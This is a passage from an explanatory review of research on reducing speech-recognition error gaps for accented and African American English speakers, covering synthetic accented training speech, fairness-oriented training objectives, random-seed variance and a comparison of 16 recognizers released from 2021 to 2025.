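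Most of the improvement didn't depend on accents. Synthetic speech in the voices of American audiobook readers lowered the test WER by 1.3 points, and accented voices lowered it by only 0.6 points more. The new sentences or the extra training speech probably account for the first 1.3 points.

Do and colleagues report one average across all the accents in each test set, so their experiment measures errors on accented speech but not the gap between accents. The WER on LibriSpeech "clean" stayed at about 2% throughout, but LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, which are not a fair comparison for video calls.

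### Random mistakes in place of an accent

*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, by Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), tests more directly whether a synthetic accent has to be accurate. The researchers took a text-to-speech program trained on American speech and adapted it to one speaker of Indian or Korean English, using ten sentences totaling about 36 seconds. A large language model then edited the sounds of each new sentence to suit the accent, for example by starting "will" with a "v". As a control, they replaced the same share of sounds at random, 19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean English.

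The random edits made the speech very hard to understand, and Whisper had a WER of 47% on the Indian version and 93% on the Korean one. But when the researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on this speech, it recognized real Indian speakers nearly as well as it did after training on the accent edits, and Korean speakers only modestly worse. Even edits based on the sounds that real Indian speakers produced usually beat random ones by less than a point. Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from making the recognizer more tolerant of varied pronunciation.

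The table gives WER averaged over three real speakers of each accent. The synthetic speech imitated only one of them.

| Fine-tuning speech | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic, adapted voice only | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Synthetic, adapted voice and accent edits | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Real recordings | 11.4% | 12.7% |

These improvements suggest that pretrained models can benefit from synthetic accents, and that Klumpp's result with HuBERT is not a general rule. But when the researchers combined real sentences with 500 synthetic ones, the synthetic ones helped only when there were no more than about eight real sentences for Indian English and 25 for Korean English. With more real sentences, training on those alone gave fewer errors. Eight sentences last about half a minute, based on the length of the ten reference sentences.

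The training and test recordings were both short sentences read aloud in similar conditions, which makes real speech especially useful. A smaller share of synthetic speech might have kept helping for longer. The study has no American test speakers, so it measures only the error rate on accented speech.

### How much transcription synthetic speech replaces

*Zero Shot Text to Speech Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Nespoli, Barreda and Naylor (2024) of Microsoft and Imperial College London, estimates how much transcription synthetic speech saves. A "zero-shot" text-to-speech program can imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio. The researchers adapted one with about 1.5 hours of speech from three Indian speakers.

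Their recognizer, trained on LibriSpeech, had a WER of 22.2% on Indian English. They fine-tuned it on different fractions of a set of real Indian English recordings, sometimes adding synthetic speech to replace the hours left out. The paper gives the full set's size as 20 hours in one place and 14 in another.

| Share of real recordings used | WER, real only | WER, real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|
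| 10% | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| 25% | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| 75% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 8.3% | – |

The abstract reports relative WER reductions of up to 5% and up to 14%, measured against different baselines. The 5% is for fine-tuning on synthetic speech alone, which lowered the WER to 21.1%, from 22.2% with the LibriSpeech recognizer. Only small amounts of synthetic speech helped, and with 12.6 hours the WER rose to 24.2%. The 14% is for adding synthetic speech to a quarter of the real recordings, compared with training on that quarter alone. With a tenth of the recordings, the reduction was 17%, which is more than the abstract's stated maximum.

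By these figures, a quarter of the recordings plus synthetic speech did slightly better than half the recordings alone, so synthetic speech roughly halved the transcription needed to reach that error rate. The true saving may be smaller, because the synthetic voices read sentences from the recordings the researchers had left out, which gave the augmented recognizer more text to train on. The WER also fell by 1.2 points between 90% and 100% of the recordings, more than between 50% and 90%, which suggests that chance or some change in the setup affected the results.

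The single-accent tests measured errors only on Indian English. A further test with eight accents also included US speakers. When the recognizer was trained on all the accents together, adding synthetic speech raised the WER from 4.95% to 5.46% for US speakers and from 8.51% to 8.64% for Indian speakers. The absolute gap narrowed from 3.6 points to 3.2, but only because the WER rose more for US speakers.

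Synthetic speech also helps less as the amount of real speech grows. Ozkose and Haznedaroglu (2026), in *Enhancing Speech Recognition through Text-to-Speech and Voice Conversion Augmentation*, worked with Turkish calls to banks. They generated speech in two commercial voices and then used voice conversion to convert it into 1,281 voices from LibriSpeech. Adding this speech to ten hours of real calls lowered the WER from 58.7% to about 47%. With 20 hours of real calls, the best result was a drop from 34.4% to 28.7%, and with 50 hours the WER fell only from 25.5% to 25.2%.

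Synthetic speech couldn't replace the real calls. A recognizer fine-tuned on 20 hours of the two commercial voices alone had a WER of 97.1%, and voice conversion lowered this only to 75.5%. The synthetic recordings also varied less in sound quality than the calls. Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025), in *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, likewise argue that synthetic speech needs to be about as diverse as real speech. The Turkish study didn't compare dialects or measure the error gap.

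The saving can continue at larger scales. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) used language models to write text in African languages and text-to-speech to read it aloud. For Hausa, a recognizer trained on 250 real hours plus 250 synthetic ones matched one trained on 500 real hours, and the synthetic speech cost less than 1% as much as real data. This experiment doesn't concern dialects either, but it shows that synthetic speech may replace some real recordings when the text is in the speakers' own language.

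### Synthetic speech for AAE

Aksënova and colleagues tested synthetic speech as training data for recognizing adult AAE speakers. They took a wav2vec 2.0 model that Google had pretrained on a million hours of YouTube audio and added about 100,000 hours of synthetic speech to the pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 hours of labeled speech.

On CORAAL, the WER fell from 12.8% to 12.1% in Atlanta and from 16.5% to 15.8% in Washington. In Princeville, where speakers use the most AAE features, it rose from 23.0% to 23.4%. The gap between Princeville and Atlanta grew from 10.2 to 11.3 points. Changes this small could again be due to chance.

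The pattern is still plausible, because the text-to-speech program was trained on audiobook recordings. Its output would have added new words and sentences but little AAE pronunciation, which may be why it didn't help with Princeville. Like the team's other tests on CORAAL, this test measured only the AAE error rate, not the error gap.

Software can produce speech that sounds closer to AAE. *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes chatbots that reply in AAE, using text from a language model and a voice copied from a short clip of a CORAAL interview. The project did not use this speech to train a recognizer. Copying voices also raises a question of consent, since people who agreed to be interviewed did not necessarily agree to have their voices copied.

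In making synthetic dialect speech, the text may be a bigger obstacle than the voice. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three language models write interviews and tweets in AAE and compared the results with CORAAL and real tweets. The models usually underused AAE grammar and often used it in the wrong contexts. In one comparison, Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people did. It also left out "is" and "are" too rarely. Poverty, gangs and absent fathers were recurring topics in the generated interviews.

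A recognizer trained on such text would get too few examples of the grammar that causes errors and too many sentences about a few topics. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may write better AAE. Developers could also skip the language model and have a text-to-speech program read sentences that AAE speakers wrote or said. Dunlap and McCoy drew their tweets from a public set of 1.1 million tweets that probably contain AAE. Tweets differ from conversation, but they could supply far more AAE sentences than CORAAL. No one seems to have published a test of a recognizer trained this way.

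## Training objectives meant to serve all groups equally

Instead of adding dialect speech, researchers can change the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual objective is the average loss over all utterances, which gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data. The alternatives give more influence to groups with high losses or try to make the model work in the same way for every group. In a test on 26 accents, they improved little on ordinary fine-tuning with Whisper but helped more with another model.

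### How the average loss favors the larger group

Suppose a training set has 900 utterances of standard English and 100 of a dialect. If the average loss is L_s on the standard utterances and L_d on the dialect ones, the usual objective is

L = (900 · L_s + 100 · L_d) / 1,000 = 0.9 · L_s + 0.1 · L_d

A change that raises L_s by 0.01 reduces this average only if it lowers L_d by more than 0.09. The table compares three hypothetical models.

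| Model | Standard loss | Dialect loss | Average over utterances | Average over the two groups | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Model A has the lowest average loss over utterances but the highest dialect loss. If the two groups count equally, B is best, with a third less dialect loss than A and slightly more loss for standard speakers. If only the worst group counts, C is best, although its dialect loss is barely lower than B's and its loss for standard speakers is much higher. C also has no gap between the groups, so it would rank first in a study that reported only the gap.

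The choice of objective matters most when the model can't perform well on both groups at once. A network large enough to fit every training utterance can bring both groups' training losses close to zero, however the objective weights them. Its errors on new speakers then depend on how well it generalizes, which the weights don't directly control.

### Three other objectives

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-served group:

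minimize max_g L_g

Here L_g is the average loss of group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g, minimizes the weighted sum of the losses, and regularly updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

The sum runs over all groups h, and η sets the speed of the updates. Suppose a dialect group and a standard group start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.6 and 0.2, and η is 1. The dialect group's weight rises to 0.60 after one update and 0.69 after two. If the losses never changed, it would reach 0.98 after ten. Normally the dialect loss falls as the group's weight grows, and once that loss drops below the standard loss, the weights shift back.

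Invariant risk minimization (IRM) favors cues that work in the same way for every group. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = Σ_e ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ)‖²

Φ stands for the features the model has learned, w is a number that multiplies them, and e is an "environment", such as an accent or a type of microphone. The gradient ∇_w measures how much the loss in that environment would change if w changed slightly. If one accent would benefit from a larger w and another from a smaller one, both gradients are far from zero and the penalty is high. IRM doesn't require equal losses, so a group can have many errors and still add nothing to the penalty.

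Spectral decoupling discourages overconfidence:

loss = average loss + λ · ‖o‖²

The vector o contains the model's raw scores for the possible outputs before it converts them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A recognizer can lower its average loss by making increasingly confident predictions from cues that work for most speakers. The penalty, which requires no group labels, discourages high confidence and may thereby help the model learn other cues.

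### Whisper and SeamlessM4T on 26 accents

In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) compared these objectives on the Edinburgh corpus of accented video calls. They divided the speakers into 26 accent groups, most of them second-language accents, and fine-tuned small adapters on top of two families of pretrained models, Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, which recognizes and translates speech in up to 100 languages.

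They tested each objective separately, then tested a weighted sum of all three and the average loss. The weights were 1 for the average loss, 1 for group DRO, 0.06 for spectral decoupling and 0.01 for IRM. Each cell below gives the WER averaged over the 26 accents, followed by the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest accent WERs.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | All combined | Group DRO | IRM | Spectral decoupling |
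|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3 / 114.0 | 26.7 / 30.1 | 24.1 / 30.8 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 38.3 / 53.2 | 35.7 / 31.5 |
| Whisper medium | 61.1 / 92.6 | 31.8 / 47.6 | 28.2 / 35.3 | 38.2 / 48.3 | 42.6 / 59.9 | 40.2 / 55.4 |
| Whisper small | 67.8 / 120.5 | 32.9 / 39.4 | 30.3 / 45.1 | 38.3 / 41.9 | 43.8 / 53.2 | 41.4 / 44.3 |
| Whisper base | 65.5 / 103.6 | 38.7 / 47.9 | 33.7 / 59.8 | 44.3 / 43.0 | 41.4 / 59.2 | 48.9 / 57.1 |
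| Whisper tiny | 96.0 / 124.0 | 48.9 / 54.1 | 41.0 / 57.8 | 51.4 / 56.9 | 55.7 / 85.1 | 57.8 / 64.0 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3 / 52.7 | 29.4 / 43.3 | 27.1 / 37.6 | 28.1 / 36.0 | 32.8 / 48.6 | 26.3 / 28.5 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2 / 42.5 | 40.5 / 50.8 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 26.8 / 38.2 | 36.3 / 48.7 | 28.3 / 34.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of Whisper's improvement. With the large model, it lowered the average WER by 31.6 points and the gap by 83.9. Combining all the objectives lowered the average by another 2.6 points but widened the gap by 0.7. The combination gave a lower average than ordinary fine-tuning in all five sizes of Whisper, but a wider gap in every size except medium.

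Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each of the three objectives used alone raised the average WER in every size of Whisper, and the gap widened in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was group DRO with Whisper base, which narrowed the gap by 4.9 points but raised the average WER by 5.6 points.

The benefit of ordinary fine-tuning may also be smaller than it looks. A gap of 114 points means Whisper large had a WER above 100% on at least one accent, which usually happens when a recognizer outputs text that nobody said. On the same corpus, Do and colleagues measured a WER of 35.1% with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned only on audiobooks, far below Whisper large's 58.3%. Fine-tuning may therefore have both taught Whisper the accents and fixed a problem with how it handled these recordings.

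With SeamlessM4T, group DRO, spectral decoupling and the two combined all lowered the average error and narrowed the gap. For the large version, spectral decoupling gave the best result, cutting the gap from 43.3 points to 28.5. IRM widened it to 48.6. Recognition of Urdu and Indian English was worse with the combination than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Swain and colleagues don't explain why the two families responded so differently. Ordinary fine-tuning may have gone badly for SeamlessM4T medium, which would make any alternative look good. The model's average WER was 40.5% after ordinary fine-tuning but 26.8% with group DRO, lower than the large model achieved with either method.

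The gap is also an unstable measure here because it depends on only two of the 26 accents, those with the best and worst scores. The corpus has about 15 hours of test speech, or about 35 minutes per accent if divided evenly, so one or two unusual speakers could determine either score.

### Long recordings and high losses

Group DRO assumes that a group with a higher loss has worse recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption often fails with CTC, the loss that Baevski and colleagues used to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0.

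Under CTC, the probability of a string of letters and blanks is the product of one probability for each time step. Suppose a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 at every step, with 50 steps per second. The loss for a single string is about 5.3 on a one-second recording and 53 on a ten-second one, although the model is equally accurate on both. Summing over all the strings that yield the transcript lowers both losses, but longer recordings still usually have a higher loss.

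In experiments by Bartelds and colleagues, Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best-recognized languages. Noise and other recording conditions can also keep a group's loss high throughout training. Because each update multiplies the previous weight, such a group can end up with nearly all the weight, leaving the others with little influence on training. The cassette recordings from Princeville could have this effect in a model trained on CORAAL.

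Dividing each loss by the recording's length did not solve the problem. CTC-DRO instead makes two changes. First, it computes each group's loss on batches with about the same total duration, roughly 50 seconds. Second, it slows the growth of weights that are already large:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g / (q_g + α)) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h / (q_h + α))

The constant α controls the smoothing. If two groups had fixed losses of 3 and 1, group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the first, while CTC-DRO with α = 0.1 would settle at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

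The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual pretrained models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of labeled speech per language. They repeated the test on two of the sets with more data, for 14 comparisons in all. Three appear below, with the character error rate of the worst language followed by the average over all six.

| Worst language and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
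|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan Chinese, MMS | 60.8% / 23.4% | 86.6% / 30.5% | 56.8% / 22.9% |
| Khmer, XLS-R | 33.2% / 17.0% | 38.0% / 25.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |
| Japanese, XLS-R | 114.8% / 29.9% | 92.9% / 36.8% | 71.5% / 23.8% |

Group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven of the 14 comparisons and the average error rate in all 14, even though the researchers kept the version of each model that had the lowest error rate on the worst language in development data. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14, by as much as 47%, and had the lowest average error rate in 13.

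Both the matched durations and the smoothing in CTC-DRO were necessary. In the set that included Japanese, MMS's error rate on the worst language was 57.5% with full CTC-DRO, 84.6% without the matched durations and 102.1% without the smoothing.

The groups in the CTC-DRO experiments are languages, with different words and writing systems, and even the improved error rates are often too high to be useful. Nobody seems to have tested CTC-DRO on African American English. The problem with recording length would arise there too, because clips from interviews, audiobooks and voice commands differ greatly in length.

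Classifiers avoid this problem because each recording gets one label regardless of its length. Kim and colleagues used group DRO to train the accent classifier with which they searched for Indian English. It reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across accents from 17.6 points to 9.8 and raised average accuracy by one point. But drawing the same number of training examples from each accent brought the standard deviation down to 11.1, so most of the reduction didn't require group DRO. They did not use group DRO to train the speech recognizer itself.

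### Giving the model the accent or hiding it

A recognizer can also adjust to each accent instead of using one compromise for all of them. Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks*, gave HuBERT a codebook of 50 learned vectors for each of five accents: American, Australian, Canadian, English and Scottish. At every moment of a recording, each layer takes an average of the vectors in the codebook for the recording's accent, weighted by their relevance at that moment, and adds it to its output.

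They took a HuBERT model pretrained on audiobooks, added the codebooks, and continued pretraining it on 620 hours of Common Voice. They then fine-tuned it on 100 labeled hours. At test time, the software doesn't need a label for the speaker's accent, because it searches for the best transcript using all five codebooks.

| Model | WER, US | WER, five training accents | WER, nine other accents |
|---|---|---|---|
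| HuBERT, all layers fine-tuned | 6.1% | 6.3% | 13.1% |
| HuBERT, first layers frozen | 5.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| HuBERT with codebooks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.9% |

Prabhu and colleagues report up to 9% fewer errors, which matches the comparison with the first row on the nine other accents. Compared with the stronger model in the second row, the reduction is about 5%. The gap between those nine accents and US English narrowed from 6.6 points to 6.0, or from 112% to 102% in relative terms, and errors for US speakers did not increase.

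The codebooks may work mainly as accent labels. When the researchers put them in only one layer, random vectors that stayed fixed during training worked as well as learned ones (8.98% WER for random, 9.01% for learned). The rest of the network could apparently learn which accent each random set represented. This is consistent with the Amazon experiment by Dheram and colleagues, in which giving the recognizer a label for whether a speaker belonged to the group narrowed the gap more than adding speech did. But an accent needs labeled training examples to get its own codebook, and none of the 14 accents was AAE.

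The opposite approach is to train the recognizer to discard information about the speaker's group. Steering a model's vectors toward another group after training barely reduced errors. *FairASR* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a gradient reversal layer during training. A small classifier learns to identify the group from the recognizer's vectors, while the reversed gradient trains the recognizer to make this harder. The paper reports much smaller disparities between demographic groups, with competitive overall accuracy.

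Prabhu and colleagues tried the same technique on accents and found no benefit. Overall WER was 9.3% with or without it, compared with 8.9% for the codebooks. A recognizer may need information about the accent to interpret an ambiguous sound, such as a "pass" that could also be "past".

### Two objectives tested on AAE

Sari, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo (2021), in *Counterfactually Fair Automatic Speech Recognition*, defined a recognizer as fair to an individual if changing the speaker's gender, age, education or race would not change the probabilities it gives to the possible transcripts. During training, they paired each utterance with a counterfactual version that had the same words in a voice from another group, and penalized the recognizer for treating the two differently.

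The literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) describes three versions of the penalty. One matches the CTC losses of the two utterances, another the model's output log probabilities, and the third the probabilities of the correct characters. Sari and colleagues tested them on CORAAL and LibriSpeech and report lower average character error rates, smaller gaps between groups and less variation between individuals. The choice of datasets suggests that they measured the racial gap by comparing CORAAL interviews with LibriSpeech audiobooks. If so, speaking style also contributes to the gap.

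Changing the voice does not change the grammar, so this training, like voice conversion, addresses pronunciation but not grammatical features such as the null copula. Changing only the voice is also difficult. Lin and colleagues point out that speech mixes words, accent and speaker identity in a single signal, so attempts to remove one of them often damage the others.

Gao, Wang and Yoo (2021), in *Seamless equal accuracy ratio for inclusive CTC speech recognition*, instead compared whole groups. A penalty on the difference between two groups' losses would be easy to reduce by making the better-served group worse. To avoid this, they added the average of the two losses to half the difference, which gives the larger loss:

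½ · |L_a − L_b| + ½ · (L_a + L_b) = max(L_a, L_b)

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty, which adds up the larger loss from every pair of groups. Each group's weight in the penalty therefore equals the number of groups with a lower loss. With seven groups, the worst-served group has a weight of 6 and the best-served has a weight of 0. With two groups, the penalty is the same quantity that group DRO minimizes.

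*Improving Multilingual Speech Recognition Systems* (Gao, 2021) gives detailed results for seven varieties of English. The training data included 8.2 hours of CORAAL interviews from Washington and 100 hours of LibriSpeech, which served as standard American English. The recognizer was not pretrained. The table shows character error rates for these two groups.

| λ | AAE | Standard American | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
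|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.1% | 14.2% | 28.9 points | 204% |
| 0.001 | 39.1% | 10.9% | 28.1 points | 257% |
| 0.01 | 43.0% | 13.7% | 29.3 points | 213% |
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 14.5% | 29.8 points | 205% |
| 1 | 45.7% | 18.2% | 27.5 points | 151% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 16.1% | 30.2 points | 188% |

The best setting for AAE speakers, λ = 0.001, removed 9% of their errors but 23% of standard speakers' errors, so the relative gap widened. Both gaps were narrowest at λ = 1, but both groups had more errors than with ordinary training, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

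Recording length may have interfered here too. The LibriSpeech utterances averaged 12.7 seconds and the CORAAL ones 2.1 seconds. The formula uses the average CTC loss per utterance, so audiobook readers could have had a higher loss than AAE speakers despite making far fewer errors. The penalty would then have given the readers more weight, which would fit their larger improvement at λ = 0.001. Chance differences between training runs could explain why such a small penalty helped all seven groups when one ten times as large did not.

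Gao also trained a smaller recognizer on CORAAL alone and applied the penalty to groups defined by age, type of work, education or gender. Character error rates were above 50% throughout. With λ = 1, the standard deviation of the error rate across nine education groups fell from 2.7 points to 1.4. The error rate fell from 61.9% to 59.2% for speakers with only elementary schooling, who had the highest rate, but rose for the other eight groups.

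### Balanced data and random seeds

*Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough* reports that models can remain uneven across groups even after fine-tuning on equal amounts of speech from each, which is an obvious remedy if the average loss favors the largest group. The experiments used wav2vec 2.0 and another speech model, with balanced data from Fair-Speech and the multilingual collection FLEURS, to predict a speaker's gender, ethnicity or economic class. Precision (the share of predictions for a group that were correct) and recall (the share of the group's members the model identified) still differed sharply between groups.

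The imbalance could have come from pretraining or fine-tuning. One method finds groups of poorly served examples without demographic labels and gives them more weight. It nearly eliminated the differences for gender but only partly reduced them for ethnicity and economic class. These results are for predicting who is speaking, not for transcription, so they don't show that gaps in word error rate remain after balanced fine-tuning. Closer evidence comes from the ordinary models that Bartelds and colleagues trained with one hour of labeled speech per language. The worst language's error rate was often more than twice the average.

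The gap can also change when researchers train the same system again. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned parts of Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognizer built on a language model, six times on 460 hours of LibriSpeech. All six runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the recordings.

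On Fair-Speech, the WER for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide for a single run. On the "clean" LibriSpeech development set, the six runs differed by only 0.04 points, so a developer who tested only on audiobooks would not notice the variation. The run with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst score on Common Voice.

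Ginjala and colleagues turned this variation into a rule of thumb. They divided the gap in WER between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups by the overall WER. If two systems were each trained only once, a difference of less than 0.30 in this measure could be due to the random seed. Fine-tuning on 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

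The same calculation can be done for the 26 accents, using the average WER as the overall WER. Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to the combined objectives changed the measure by more than 0.30 in only two of the seven models, Whisper base and Whisper tiny, and increased it in both. Spectral decoupling with SeamlessM4T large lowered it by 0.39. The 0.30 threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a different model and larger groups, and the variation across 26 small accent groups is probably greater.

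The direct way to check is to repeat the training runs. Bartelds and colleagues did this with four seeds on the two language sets where CTC-DRO had helped the worst-performing language least, and found that the largest gains held up. For systems fine-tuned on 460 hours, Ginjala and colleagues estimate that five runs of each system would be needed to reliably detect a change of 0.5 in the ratio between the worst and best ethnic groups' error rates. With 960 hours, one run of each would be enough.

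## Sixteen systems released from 2021 to 2025

Developers usually improve speech recognizers by training larger models on more audio, without giving any group special weight. If this closed the error gap, they would not need to collect dialect speech or change the training objective. In *Connecting the Dots*, Alexander Metzger, Aruna Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognizers, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual ASR (November 2025), on the same recordings and found no steady decline in the gap. The recordings include no AAE, so evidence on AAE speakers has to come from other tests.

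### The gap to the worst-served accent

The 16 systems come from eight organizations and include three versions of Whisper. Metzger and colleagues tested them on four collections that the developers had not used as benchmarks. In the Speech Accent Archive, people with different first languages read the same paragraph. In L2-Arctic, second-language speakers read sentences and, in a small separate part, describe pictures. In OpenSLR83, people from Britain and Ireland read aloud. In ALLSTAR, native and second-language speakers read *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences. Counting the parts separately gives eight datasets.

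For each dataset, the researchers found the accent with the highest average WER across all the systems and subtracted the standard accent's WER from it. The standard accent was MAE in every dataset except OpenSLR83, where it was standard southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English in OpenSLR83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

Using the worst accent to measure the gap makes it larger than a typical accent would, especially when there are few speakers. ALLSTAR has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, about five per language, so one person who is hard to transcribe can determine which accent comes out worst. The worst accent was Vietnamese for *The Little Prince*, Cantonese for the Declaration, and Nkore, a language of Uganda, for both lists of sentences. In the unscripted part of L2-Arctic, the only recording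 of the standard accent is of one of the researchers.

### The trend over four years

Metzger and colleagues tested whether newer systems had smaller gaps by calculating the rank correlation between release date and gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before it, and 0 would mean no trend. The gap declined reliably in two of the eight datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the read sentences in L2-Arctic (−0.60).

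The gap remained in both datasets. In L2-Arctic, the most accurate system for Vietnamese speakers had a 10-point gap. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew again in the newest systems, and Omnilingual's was about 9 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

The other six datasets are limited evidence against progress. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. The eight datasets also share speakers, since four come from ALLSTAR and two from L2-Arctic. The gap declined in two of the four collections. The results rule out a fast and regular decline, but they don't show that the gap is permanent.

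All these gaps are absolute differences in error rate. The newer systems often had error rates near zero for MAE speakers, so the relative gap could have widened even where the absolute gap narrowed.

### When a newer system does worse

Some newer systems performed much worse than older ones on the worst-served accent. The largest decline was 65 points, between Whisper large-v2 (December 2022) and Meta's MMS (May 2023), on short sentences read by Nkore speakers. Whisper large-v2 also correctly transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep", which NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, transcribed as "turn me a say".

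Metzger and colleagues measured this by taking every pair of systems in which the newer one had the higher WER and averaging the increases.

| Dataset | Worst-served accent | Average loss, that accent | Average loss, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
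| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| ALLSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 points | 2.3 points |
| ALLSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |

The average loss was larger for the worst-served accent in every dataset, and the difference was statistically reliable in all but OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. Part of the difference arises because losses are measured in percentage points. If a newer system makes 50% more errors for every group, a WER of 4% rises by 2 points and a WER of 20% rises by 10. Groups with high error rates would also have larger improvements in points, but the researchers don't report average improvements for comparison.

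The order of release also matters less than it would for successive versions of one product. Meta built MMS to recognize more than 1,000 languages and acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard tests, so anyone who needed only English could have kept using Whisper.

### Which tests developers report

Metzger and colleagues blame the losses on the choice of benchmarks. Developers run standard tests partly to check that a new model hasn't become worse at something. If those tests contain mostly mainstream speech, developers will notice and fix a loss for mainstream speakers but can miss a loss for anyone else. The researchers counted 61 tests on English speech in the reports on the 16 systems, which belong to ten model families. Only 12 used a dataset chosen or built to cover a variety of accents. The reports on four families, including MMS and Omnilingual, listed no such test.

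A dataset with many accents doesn't help much if developers report only the average result. The MMS report gives results for Common Voice as a whole, in which MAE is by far the most common English accent, so a large drop in accuracy for a small group would barely change the figure.

The researchers' count of 12 tests leaves out AAE. It omits OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL and the CORAAL test in the report on Google's Universal Speech Model, which the researchers cite as the source for Google's Chirp 3. Adding both would give 14 tests out of 62, still less than a quarter.

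The count doesn't establish that the missing tests caused the losses. MMS and Omnilingual fit the explanation, but they also cover far more languages than the others, which could hurt their English. Canary-Qwen's developers used three multi-accent datasets out of nine, and the model still had a WER 10 points higher than Whisper large-v2's for Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that developers have already tuned leading recognizers to public tests, which is separate evidence that benchmarks influence development.

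Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, give a more controlled example of a loss that is hidden in the average. They connected Whisper large-v2's audio encoder to a language model, then removed the encoder's top layers two at a time to reduce computation. After each cut, they retrained the connection between the encoder and the language model and tested the system on Fair-Speech.

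| Layers removed (of 32) | WER, everyone | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 22.7% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 31.7% |

The first cut lowered the overall WER slightly but raised the WER for Black speakers by 0.9 points, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would have accepted it as an improvement. The 0.9-point rise could be chance, because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and a different random seed can shift results on Fair-Speech by more than that. Later cuts raised the WER for Black speakers much more than the first cut did, but they also raised the overall WER, so the developer would have noticed the problem.

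### Commercial systems in the Pacific Northwest

The 2020 audit compared Black speakers in the eastern United States with white speakers in California. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this regional difference by using only long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. It tested four commercial systems on 16 speakers, four each African American, white, Chicano and Yakama (a Native American people in Washington State). All the speakers read words in the frame "write ___ today".

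| System | White | African American | Yakama | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

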